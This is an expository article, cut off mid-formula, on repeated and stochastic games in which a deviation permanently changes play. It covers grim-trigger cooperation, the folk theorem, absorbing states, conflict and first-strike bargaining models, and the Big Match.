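# Repeated games in which a single deviation permanently changes the game

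## Repeated games, punishment and states that cannot be left

In game theory, a repeated game is a model in which players face the same choice against each other again and again. Economists and political scientists use it to explain how cooperation can last without a court or police force to uphold it, because a player who cheats today can expect the other side to retaliate later. This explanation depends on the other side still being able to retaliate, and some moves permanently weaken or remove that ability. For example, a state may capture the only defensible pass on a border, or a firm may bankrupt its one competitor. After such a move the players are in a different game, and nothing they do later restores the old one. Cooperation can sometimes survive even when such moves are available, but the threat of retaliation that ordinarily protects it is often weaker and in some cases gone.

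### How a threat sustains cooperation

The single round that the players repeat is the stage game. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each pair of choices gives each of them a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is (A's comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
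| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

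Players in a repeated game compare streams of payoffs, so they must weigh later payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, for instance, a round is a year, so a farmer with δ = 0 ignores next year's payoff and a farmer with δ = 1 values it as much as this year's. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. Experimenters use this second reading because they cannot run an infinite game in a laboratory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents, follows the standard procedure, in which the game continues after each round with probability δ and otherwise stops. At δ = 0.9, such a game lasts ten rounds on average.

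A stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on then has the average (or normalised) payoff

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ in front of the sum puts the total on the scale of a single round. A payoff of 3 in every round adds up to 3/(1 − δ), and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3.

Now suppose both players adopt the following strategy: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, and after the first defection defect forever. Game theorists call it the grim trigger. A player who sticks to the plan averages 3. A player who cheats gets 5 in that round, after which the partner defects in every round, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, for 1 a round. Cheating is therefore worth

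5(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 5 − 4δ.

Cooperation holds if its payoff of 3 per round is at least the cheater's average of 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. A cheater averages 1.4 at δ = 0.9 but 3.8 at δ = 0.3, where the threat no longer deters cheating. Putting off the cheating does not help, because the same comparison comes up in every round. The threat is also believable. Once each player expects the other to defect, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so punishing is in the punisher's own interest.

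Equivalently, cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in present terms. Their present value grows without limit as δ approaches 1, which is why patience helps cooperation in ordinary repeated games. This influence of expected later rounds on what players do now is called the shadow of the future. A known last round undermines cooperation because nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect there. They then have no later cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that with a fixed finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is defection throughout, although experiments and anecdote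 suggest that people often cooperate anyway when the number of rounds is large.

### The folk theorem and what it takes for granted

How much threats can achieve in other games depends on how badly the other players can hurt a player. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the dilemma above it is 1, since a partner who always defects leaves a choice between 0 and 1, and no partner can hold a player who chooses well to less than that. The grim trigger already imposes this worst penalty, so no other scheme could support cooperation in every round at a δ below 1/2.

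The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff. An outcome is feasible if some pattern of actions produces it, and the pattern can change from round to round. Suppose A and B cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B cooperates. Very patient players then average about 4 and 1.5. B still gets more than the 1 it would get under permanent defection, so the threat of permanent defection can keep B cooperating. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium at any δ, so the theorem does not imply that players will reach 3 each.

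In the simplest proof, everyone plays the agreed actions, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff from then on. For δ close enough to 1, the loss outweighs any gain from a single round. But punishing may also hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. Friedman's early remedy was to punish by returning to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, where no player gains by deviating alone, as the grim trigger does in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that threats as severe as the minmax payoff can also be credible. With two players, each minmaxes the other for a set number of rounds after any deviation. With three or more, the proof needs what they call full dimensionality, roughly that payoffs can vary separately for each player, so that the group can reward the punishers.

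One well-known assumption of the theorem is that players see what the others did. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) starts from this form of the theorem and tries to extend it to players who cannot observe each other perfectly. A less obvious assumption is that the same game can still be played after a deviation. The proof uses the same minmax payoff and the same set of feasible outcomes in every round. In the dilemma, the cheated partner must still be in the game and able to hold the cheater to 1 a round by defecting. If cheating instead secured the cheater 4 a round whatever the partner did, the threat to defect forever would not deter cheating, and a more patient player would value the gain from cheating more.

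### Stochastic games and absorbing states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the standard model for games that change as people play them, before the folk theorems were published. The model has several states, each with its own stage game, and current moves affect both the payoffs and the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the version that Renault (2019) sets out in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, the players see the current state each round and choose their actions simultaneously. Each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the actions, and the actions become public. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that also depend on the current state and the actions. An ordinary repeated game is the special case with only one state.

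Shapley studied two players with directly opposed interests, and in his games, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, play had some chance of ending at every step. That chance has the same effect as a discount factor. Later authors allowed any number of players and any mixture of common and conflicting interests. The state can also change independently of the players' actions. In *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025), the state is the players' ranking by income, which changes only by chance. An irreversible deviation is the opposite case, because a player's own move triggers the change.

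An absorbing state is one that play cannot leave, whatever actions the players choose. If q(k | k, i, j) is the probability of staying in state k when the players choose actions i and j, then k is absorbing if this probability equals 1 for every i and every j. An absorbing game is a stochastic game with only one state that is not absorbing, so the state changes at most once. Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, began the study of the general class, for two players with opposed interests.

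In its barest form the structure looks like this:

- Open state, everyone continues → open state
- Open state, anyone quits → closed state
- Closed state, any moves whatever → closed state

Munk and Solan (2020), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, define a quitting game in this way, but they allow several closed states, and which one follows can depend on who quits. Absorbing games in general are less restricted. In *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin and Vigeral (2018) assign each pair of actions a payoff for the current round, a probability of absorption, and a second payoff for every round after absorption. An attempt to seize something permanently can therefore fail, and a move can lower a player's payoff in the current round but raise it in every round after absorption.

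Renault has a small example that gives a feel for how permanence alters play. Player 1 wants a high payoff and player 2 wants player 1 to have a low one. A star means that the payoff lasts forever:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1* |
| **Bottom** | 1* | 0* |

Top is the cautious row for player 1. At worst it yields 0 this round and another try. Bottom can win at once, but against Right it yields 0 in every round from then on. If both players play optimally, player 1's expected average payoff is 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)), which is 1/2 when only the present round counts and about 0.91 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, player 1 should choose Bottom only about one round in eleven, which is enough to keep player 2 from safely playing Left every round.

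Definitions of an absorbing state differ on whether players still have choices after reaching it, which affects whether they can punish each other. *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces* (Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg, 2009) lets players keep choosing among actions, so they go on playing an ordinary repeated game. Because the players have opposed interests, this remaining game has a single value and can be replaced by a fixed payoff. That replacement may not work when players also have interests in common. Two players locked forever in the prisoner's dilemma above can still reward and punish each other, and the folk theorem applies to them in full. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2022) leaves each player only one action after absorption, so that play is "strategically over". This stricter definition rules out punishment after absorption, while under the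 looser one it depends on what the players can still do to each other.

Absorbing games are also harder to analyse than their simple structure suggests. An equilibrium exists for any fixed δ below 1, but it is hard to find a single plan that remains at least nearly an equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players. Mathematicians have proved that such a plan exists for two and three players. The general question for four or more players was still open when Solan and Vieille (2025) settled it for one further class of games in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*. In ordinary repeated games, the problem is instead that there are too many equilibria.

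### Chosen and forced permanence

The grim trigger and an absorbing state can produce the same payoffs, 1 for each player in every round, forever. They differ because a player who defects forever in an ordinary repeated game chooses to do so and could stop in any round. If both players stopped, each would get 3 per round again instead of 1, which gives the cheater some reason to hope that the partner will relent.

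Because the punishment is a choice, players can also choose how long it lasts. Say that a defection brings n rounds of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. A cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in each of those n rounds, so the threat works if

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough when δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough from about δ = 0.62 and three from about 0.54, and the requirement falls towards 1/2 as the punishment gets longer. Players who are a little more patient than the minimum can therefore forgive after a limited punishment. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* uses such limited punishments in its code, although its thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma come from the permanent threat. An absorbing state cannot be shortened in this way. The players cannot return to the old arrangement, even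 if the one who deviated regrets it and the victim would gladly go back.

### Three kinds of permanent change

Irreversible moves have different consequences. In Kohlberg's original case, all future payoffs stay the same once play reaches an absorbing payoff. Two siblings who share a house might be an example, if one of them can sell it and keep most of the money. After the sale, each has a set amount, and neither can change the other's.

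In conflicts, power more commonly shifts while play continues. The country that captured the mountain pass still faces its neighbour every year, and the neighbour can still raid, trade or refuse to trade. But the capture has changed each side's chance of winning and permanently raised the winner's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the loser can hold it to. If that payoff is below what the winner got from cooperation, fear of retaliation can still deter the seizure, though less strongly than before. If it is higher, no retaliation by the loser can leave the winner worse off than it was under cooperation. Such a game may never settle into one absorbing state and can instead move among many, so long as none of them leads back to the old balance.

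A move can also remove a player, as when a firm bankrupts its competitor or one side in a war destroys the other. If there were only two players, nobody is left to punish the deviation. In a larger group, the survivors play a new stage game with one fewer player, and they could punish the deviator on the victim's behalf, but it is doubtful that they would if each of them is also better off with the victim gone.

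## When seizing a permanent gain beats cooperating

Some irreversible moves are worth making even though the victim can still retaliate. Whether a move is worth making depends on three payoffs. Let c be a player's payoff per round from cooperating, d the payoff in the round of a deviation, and w the payoff in every round after it. Because w includes the other players' responses, it is low if they can retaliate hard and high if the deviation has put the deviator beyond their reach.

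### The condition for cooperation

A player who always cooperates averages c. A player who deviates now receives d once, which has a weight of 1 − δ in the average, and w in all later rounds, which together have a weight of δ. Cooperation therefore holds only if

c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, putting off the deviation does not help.

The grim trigger is the case c = 3, d = 5 and w = 1. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) derives the same inequality for two countries that contest a resource R in every period. While both stay unarmed, they split it, so c = R/2. A country that buys a few guns when the other has none wins all of it, so d = R if fighting destroys nothing. Both then arm and fight in every later period, leaving each with w = R/4. Peace can hold if δ is at least 2/3.

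The condition has to hold for every player, and even then it only makes cooperation possible. Experiments on the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma are consistent with this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where no equilibrium supports cooperation, it declined to low levels as subjects gained experience. Their later survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), reports that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium does support it.

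### Four cases

The right-hand side of the condition is a weighted average of d and w, with weights set by δ. It equals d for a player who cares only about the present and is close to w for a very patient player. The effect of patience therefore depends on whether d and w lie above or below c.

| | w below c | w above c |
|---|---|---|
| **d above c** | Cooperation holds if δ is at least (d − c)/(d − w) | Cooperation fails at every δ |
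| **d below c** | Cooperation holds at every δ | Cooperation holds only if δ is at most (c − d)/(w − d) |

Ordinary repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma have d above c and w below it, which is why patience helps there. Now keep c = 3 and d = 5 and let w rise, as it would if the deviation weakened the victim more and more:

| w | Change in each later round | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Average length of a game with that δ |
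|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.8 | −0.2 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 3.6 | +0.6 | none | – |

At w = 2.8 the victim can still punish the deviator, but only by 0.2 a round, so it takes an average of ten later rounds to offset the immediate gain of 2. A small further rise in w removes the threshold. At w = 3.6 the formula gives a threshold of 1.43, which no discount factor can reach. The deviator now gains 2 immediately and 0.6 in every later round, for a total present value of 2 + 0.6δ/(1 − δ). This is 2.6 at δ = 0.5, 7.4 at δ = 0.9 and 61.4 at δ = 0.99. The gain from deviating is therefore larger in longer-lasting relationships, although players would not cooperate at any discount factor.

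Patience undermines cooperation most when seizing the gain lowers a player's payoff at first. For example, a firm might sell at a loss to bankrupt its only competitor, earning 1 a round instead of 3 during the price war and 3.6 a round afterwards. With d = 1 and w = 3.6, the firm averages 1 + 2.6δ from deviating, which is less than 3 as long as δ is below about 0.77. It would average 2.3 at δ = 0.5, so it leaves its competitor alone, but at δ = 0.9 it would average 3.34, so it attacks. The price war is an investment that costs 2 now and returns 0.6 in every later round, so the firm needs at least three and a third later rounds on average to recover the cost.

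Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found in a model of conflict that valuing the future more can increase waste. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, derive a critical discount factor above which two rivals fight instead of settling. For such rivals, the usual advice to lengthen the relationship would backfire. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, notes that a state that expects to decline has a stronger incentive for war now the more it values the future, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma valuing the future supports cooperation.

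If neither d nor w exceeds c, countries don't need threats to deter an attack. A country that would lose by capturing the pass, both in the year of the attack and in every later year, won't capture it, no matter how patient it is.

### Attempts that can fail

So far w has been a sure thing, but most attempts to seize something permanently can go wrong. Say an attempt succeeds with chance q. After success the player gets W in every later round, and after failure L, which includes any punishment. The expected payoff is then

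w = qW + (1 − q)L.

For a very patient player the round of the attempt hardly counts, so all that matters is whether w exceeds c. It does if q is greater than the critical chance

(c − L)/(W − L).

Suppose two players share a pie of 6 in every round, 3 each, and the winner of a fight takes the whole pie forever while the loser gets 0. The critical chance is then 3/6, or 1/2. A 0.6 chance of winning this fight is worth 3.6, the value of w in the earlier examples. A player who gets only 1 should fight at any chance above 1/6, while the partner who gets 5 should fight only if its own chance is above 5/6. When the winner takes everything, a very patient player is content only if its fraction of the pie is at least as large as its chance of winning. Peace under an unequal split can therefore break down even when the poorer player is likely to lose the fight.

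With less patient players the round of the attempt matters as well, and the critical chance becomes

[c − (1 − δ)d − δL] / [δ(W − L)].

For the player with a share of 3, at δ = 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 0.46 when it brings 5 in the first round, or 0.54 when it brings only 1. At δ = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.17 and 0.83. Less patient players therefore accept a lower chance of success when the first round of the attempt brings more than their share from cooperating, and require a higher chance when it brings less.

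Anything that shrinks the prize or worsens defeat raises the critical chance. If fighting permanently destroys a quarter of the pie, the winner gets 4.5, and a very patient player with a share of 3 needs a 2/3 chance of winning. If the pie is undamaged but defeat means death, which the player values at −6 a round instead of 0, the critical chance is 3/4. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this kind of reasoning to question the common view that offensive weapons always make war more likely. If such weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive.

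The payoff after failure can matter more than the prize. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed or is forgiven, the player goes back to 3 a round. Then L equals c and the critical chance is zero, so a very patient player should try to take everything, however small the chance of success. A mild punishment that leaves the player with 2 a round raises the critical chance to 1/4. Punishing failures can therefore deter attempts even where nobody could punish a success, provided that the others can detect them, which matters most for slow attempts.

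### Buying restraint with better terms

The player with a share of 1 may be tempted to deviate only because that share is too small. If that player has an even chance of winning, w is 3, and raising the share from 1 to 3 removes the temptation. The condition for cooperation applies to one division at a time, so when one division fails, another division of the same total may still meet it. The remaining question is whether any single division meets the condition for every player.

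Very patient players will cooperate only if each gets at least their own w. Both shares come out of the cooperative total, so cooperation is possible only if the two values of w add up to no more than that total. They add up to exactly the total if fighting destroys nothing and the order of moves doesn't matter. For example, if A wins with probability 0.6, A's w is 3.6 and B's is 2.4, which add up to the whole pie of 6. If fighting permanently destroys anything, the two values add up to less than the total.

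A first-strike advantage can prevent a peaceful split. Suppose A and B are dividing a pie worth 6, and whoever strikes first wins all of it with probability 0.6. Each can expect 3.6 from striking first, so a split would need to total 7.2 to keep both from attacking. Giving A 3.6 leaves B with 2.4, so B attacks, and an equal split leaves each of them short by 0.6. Their expectations conflict because only one of them can strike first. If they fight, the one who does gets 3.6 on average and the other gets 2.4, for a total of 6.

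Fearon's version of the test adds the costs of fighting. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, p_s A's chance if B does, and c_A and c_B each side's cost of war as a fraction of what is at stake. No peaceful division is self-enforcing if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

In the example the left side is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so peace needs combined costs of at least a fifth of the pie. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead lets fighting permanently destroy a fixed fraction of the pie. In that version a loss of one sixth would be enough here, because it lowers each player's w from 3.6 to 3. Fearon stresses that even when the test fails, there are agreements that both sides would prefer to war. This is a commitment problem because neither side can trust the other to keep such an agreement.

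Even when the test is passed, cooperation can fail if the players cannot divide the total freely. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) gives an example in which player 1 can quit at the start and secure 1/2 in every round, leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 1 continues, player 2 can quit and secure 1/2 in the same way. If both continue, the total available is 1 a round, just enough to give each of them a half. But they can share it only if player 1 takes everything for N rounds and player 2 takes everything from then on. With a discount factor of δ, this gives each a half on average only if δᴺ = 1/2, which is possible at δ = 0.5, at about 0.71 and 0.79, and at further values closer to 1. At every discount factor between these values, player 1 quits at once.

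Powell points out that a lottery for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as the war, would spare both sides the losses of fighting, so indivisibility does not in itself rule out a bargain. But the loser of the draw then has a share of 0, and if defeat in war would bring nothing worse, the loser's critical chance is also zero. A promise to respect the result is therefore worth little unless someone can enforce it.

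Terms also have to hold up over time. Powell's general test, which Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, first set out, applies when the amount that each side can secure by fighting is about to change. Suppose B is strong today and A will be strong from the next round on. To keep the peace, A can give B the whole pie today, but from tomorrow A will not accept less than A could then get by fighting. Write m_B for the average payoff that B can lock in by fighting now, and m_A for what A will be able to lock in next round. With a pie of 6, peace requires

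m_B + δm_A ≤ 6.

Suppose the pie is 6 a round, fighting destroys a tenth of it, so that the winner gets 5.4 a round, and δ is 0.9. If B's chance of winning is 0.6 today, B can lock in an expected 3.24 a round by fighting. If A's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the next round, A will then be able to lock in 4.32. B's 3.24 plus A's 4.32 discounted by δ is 7.13, which is more than the pie, so B fights today. A's best offer, which includes the entire pie in the first round, would be worth only 2.11 a round to B. Had A's chance risen only to 0.5, the sum would be 5.67, and A could offer B enough to prevent a fight. Powell treats first-strike advantages in the same way, because a player who holds back lets the other strike first and so shifts power in the other's favour.

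Powell's test shows why a generous offer today may not be enough to prevent a fight. A would promise B more in later rounds, but once A is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. The two may therefore fight even if they know each other's strength and intentions perfectly.

### Whatever the discount factor

Writers on irreversible conflict sometimes claim that repetition cannot support cooperation. Fearon's example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. He argues that no shadow of the future is long enough to make them cooperate, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

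Whether that follows depends on the killer's own payoffs. For a given arrangement, cooperation fails at every δ between 0 and 1 only if d and w are both at least c and at least one of them is greater than c. The gunslingers meet this condition if a shot in the back carries no risk and life is better with the other man gone. But suppose they also trade with each other, and the survivor would get only 2 a round without a partner. With c = 3 and d = 5, they can then keep the peace if δ is at least 2/3, even though neither could retaliate after being shot. Removing a player ends the threat of retaliation but also loses whatever that player contributed, and this loss matters more the more patient the killer is.

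A stronger version of the claim covers every possible division of the cooperative total. It requires the players' values of d to sum to at least that total, and their values of w to do the same, with at least one of the two sums exceeding it. If the cooperative total is 6 and each player has d = 5 and w = 3.6, the sums are 10 and 7.2, so no division sustains cooperation at any discount factor. If d is 1 instead, the first sum is 2, and an equal split sustains cooperation for discount factors up to the familiar threshold of 0.77.

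Losses in the round of the attempt can therefore sustain cooperation among impatient players, but they never deter the most patient ones. If such losses lower d to −17 while w remains 3.6, the threshold rises from 0.77 to 0.97. Players above the threshold still deviate, because a single loss matters little to them over a very long future. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find this pattern for countries that can permanently eliminate a defeated rival by incurring a fixed payoff loss. A large enough loss preserves peace at moderate patience, but lasting cooperation becomes impossible as δ approaches 1.

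Permanence matters as much as the size of the gain. If the deviator received 3.6 for only ten rounds after the deviation and 1 in every later round, patient players would again cooperate. With d = 5, they would need a δ of about 0.89 or higher. A long but temporary advantage only raises the patience needed for cooperation.

*When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) presents a model in which the strong claim is true. Two players can either enlarge a pie or try to enlarge their own share of it. A player who grabs a bigger share keeps it, because the other can then only defend what is left. As the pie grows, a grab becomes worth more while the value of further growth stays the same, so beyond some size grabbing is better than growing the pie. Players who expect growth to stop at that size have less reason to contribute just before it. The same reasoning applies at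 successively smaller sizes, until growth stops where completely short-sighted players would have stopped it, whatever the discount factor. The players still cooperate while the pie is small.

Fearon doubts that real conflicts often reach the extreme case. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same military technology. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of workable bargains without eliminating it, which makes war from other causes more likely.

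## Why the folk theorem does not carry over to absorbing games

Comparing c, d and w tests one arrangement at a time, whereas the folk theorem covers a range of outcomes. Economists have extended the theorem to stochastic games, but the best-known extensions assume that players can recover from whatever has happened. An irreversible move violates that assumption, and some absorbing games have no efficient equilibrium at any discount factor, even though no player in them can profit by seizing anything.

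### Folk theorems for games that can recover

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a folk theorem that covers many of the games economists study. Dutta concluded that stochastic and ordinary repeated games are fundamentally alike for very patient players, although a stochastic game offers many more ways to deviate. Renault and Ziliotto, in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*, list the assumptions behind this result. Neither the payoffs that players can reach in the long run nor their long-run minmax payoffs can depend on the starting state. The set of reachable payoffs must also have full dimension, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players.

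In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) allow players to see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. They assume that the game is irreducible, meaning that every state can eventually lead to every other and no single player can prevent this. The other players can then make sure that the current state has little effect on the distant future. Hörner, Sugaya, Takahashi and Vieille (2011) also study noisy signals, using a method that, according to Renault and Ziliotto, applies when the equilibrium payoffs of very patient players do not depend on the initial state.

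These assumptions make the state unimportant to patient players. Suppose a deviation puts the others in a bad state that takes them 50 rounds to leave. At δ = 0.9999, those rounds carry only about 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so nearly all of the punishment is still to come. If they can never leave, the bad state carries almost all of the weight.

### How absorption changes the payoffs

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, and suppose that A gains permanent control by defecting while B cooperates. A gets 5 and B gets 0 in that round. The game then moves to a closed state, where A gets 3.6 and B gets 0.4 in every round, whatever they do. All other combinations of moves leave the game open. For very patient players, the two states look like this (A's payoff comes first in each pair):

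| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run payoffs within reach | (3, 3), (0, 5), (1, 1), (3.6, 0.4) and any mixture of them | (3.6, 0.4) only |
| A's minmax payoff | 1 | 3.6 |
| B's minmax payoff | 1 | 0.4 |

Cooperation fails at every δ, as it did before with d = 5 and w = 3.6, because B would have to punish A after the seizure, when A's minmax payoff is 3.6. Applying the ordinary folk theorem to the open state alone would wrongly suggest that patient players can sustain 3 each, because 3 is more than 1.

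Suppose instead that the closed state reopens with a chance of 1 in 10 after each round, whatever A does, and that both players defect forever once it has reopened. The seizure then lasts ten rounds on average. In the long run A's minmax payoff is 1 from either state, the players can reach the same payoffs from both, and Dutta's assumptions hold. Cooperation is possible if δ is at least about 0.85. If the chance of reopening is only 1 in 100, δ must be at least about 0.97, and the required δ approaches 1 as the chance approaches zero. A chance of reopening does not make the game irreducible, because A could keep it out of the closed state forever by never seizing control.

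A folk theorem can still hold in a game with absorbing states if players reach them slowly. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study players who can adjust their actions often while the state changes rarely. Firms, for example, may change their research spending every day although breakthroughs are infrequent. The model can have several absorbing states, as when the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market permanently. Shorter rounds make players more patient from one round to the next, but they also make the state less likely to change in any one round. A deviator is therefore unlikely to reach an absorbing state before the others can respond, whereas a single move is enough in the example above.

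Even then, the theorem needs a new definition of which payoffs are achievable. Pęski and Wiseman point out that a feasible outcome may not be an equilibrium even if it gives every player more than the minmax payoff after every possible history, because punishments must also consist of payoffs that the players would accept. They look for a set of payoffs for each state that meets two conditions. Players must be able to produce each payoff through their current actions, followed by payoffs from the sets for the states that come next. Each payoff must also give every player at least as much as the worst the others could impose using only payoffs from these sets after a change of state. Under some technical assumptions, the largest sets that meet both conditions give the equilibrium payoffs as rounds become very short. These sets usually differ between states.

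### Equilibria that come and go

Without such conditions, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not converge as players become more patient. In an ordinary repeated game, this set approaches a fixed limit as δ approaches 1. Renault and Ziliotto asked whether the same holds for stochastic games with finitely many states and actions. It does for stationary equilibria, in which players' actions depend only on the current state. Polynomial inequalities define these equilibria, and sets defined that way cannot oscillate forever as δ approaches 1. But stationary strategies exclude the threats behind a folk theorem, because those threats depend on what players did earlier.

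When strategies can depend on the past, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not converge as the discount factor approaches 1. In one example, two players can share a total equally only by taking turns receiving all of it, and this gives an equal split only at certain discount factors. At those discount factors, player 2's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and at all others it is 0. Both kinds occur arbitrarily close to 1, so the set has no limit. The same two sets appear when the game has a fixed number of rounds, the larger when that number is even and the smaller when it is odd.

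This example is fragile. If the players could watch a fair coin toss when they reach the point of sharing, they could let it decide who takes everything, and an equal split would be an equilibrium at every discount factor. Small changes to the payoffs would also remove the problem, because there would then be more than one way to split the total equally.

Renault and Ziliotto therefore give a second example, an absorbing game that behaves in the same way even after small changes to its payoffs. With one choice of the numbers they allow, it looks like this (a star again means that the payoffs last forever):

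| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | −5, −5* |
| **Middle** | 1, 1* | 0, 0* |
| **Bottom** | −5, −5* | 3, 0* |

Player 1, who chooses the row, can get 1 forever by playing Middle against Left. Or both players can play Top and Left for N rounds and then switch together to Bottom and Right, which gives player 1 an average of 3δᴺ. If 3δᴺ = 1, player 1 is indifferent between the two plans and willing to randomise between them in the first round. Player 2's expected payoff can then be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the probabilities player 1 uses. At all other values of the discount factor δ, no equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff between 1/2 and 3/4. The extra equilibria depend on player 1's exact indifference, which a tiny change in δ destroys.

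In their longer paper, Renault and Ziliotto go further with a game in which players see only a public signal of the current state. For one choice of parameters, both players get between 0.25 and 0.35 in every equilibrium at some discount factors, and between 0.65 and 0.75 in every equilibrium at others. Both sets include discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. This remains true if the players can communicate or follow a mediator's advice. Renault and Ziliotto doubt that an expert could give a good answer if asked what extremely patient players would do in this game. However, they built the game, which has 13 states and four actions per player, to show what is possible. In the two simpler examples, they consider the limits of the stationary equilibria natural outcomes.

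Such jumps matter because nobody knows a discount factor exactly. Game theorists therefore look for a uniform equilibrium, a plan under which no player can gain more than a very small amount, on average, by deviating, at any discount factor close enough to 1 or in any sufficiently long finite game. A payoff is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, however small the permitted gain, such plans can produce payoffs as close to it as desired. The game with the two separate ranges has no such payoff. Neyman (2026) adds in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that a firm or government usually contains people who value the future differently. Neyman proves that in games with finitely many states, if a uniform equilibrium payoff exists, for any small range of time preferences a single plan is nearly an equilibrium throughout the range.

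### The Big Match

Finding a plan that works at every high discount factor can be difficult even in a very small game. Gillette introduced the standard example in 1957, and Blackwell and Ferguson analysed it in 1968 under the name of the Big Match. The players have directly opposed interests, and the table shows player 1's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

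If player 1 plays Bottom, the game continues and player 1 earns 1 in that round if player 2 plays Right. Playing Top ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 1 forever if player 2 plays Left in that round, and 0 forever otherwise.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. For a known δ, player 1 can also guarantee 1/2, by playing Top in each round with probability

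(1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

Player 1 plays Top with probability 1/11 at δ = 0.9 and 1/101 at δ = 0.99. This probability approaches zero as player 1 becomes more patient, but a player 1 who never plays Top can end up with nothing, because player 2 can then safely play Left in every round. So no single probability works for all patient players.

A schedule of probabilities fixed in advance fails as well. If it makes player 1 almost certain to play Top eventually, player 2 can play Right in every round, and player 1 ends up with 0 forever. Otherwise, after some round, player 1 is very unlikely to play Top. Player 2 can play Right until that round and Left afterwards, so player 1 gets almost nothing in a long game.

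To do better, player 1 has to react to what player 2 has done. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, gives the rule. After n rounds, of which player 2 has played Right in g, player 1 plays Top with probability

1/(M + g − n/2)²,

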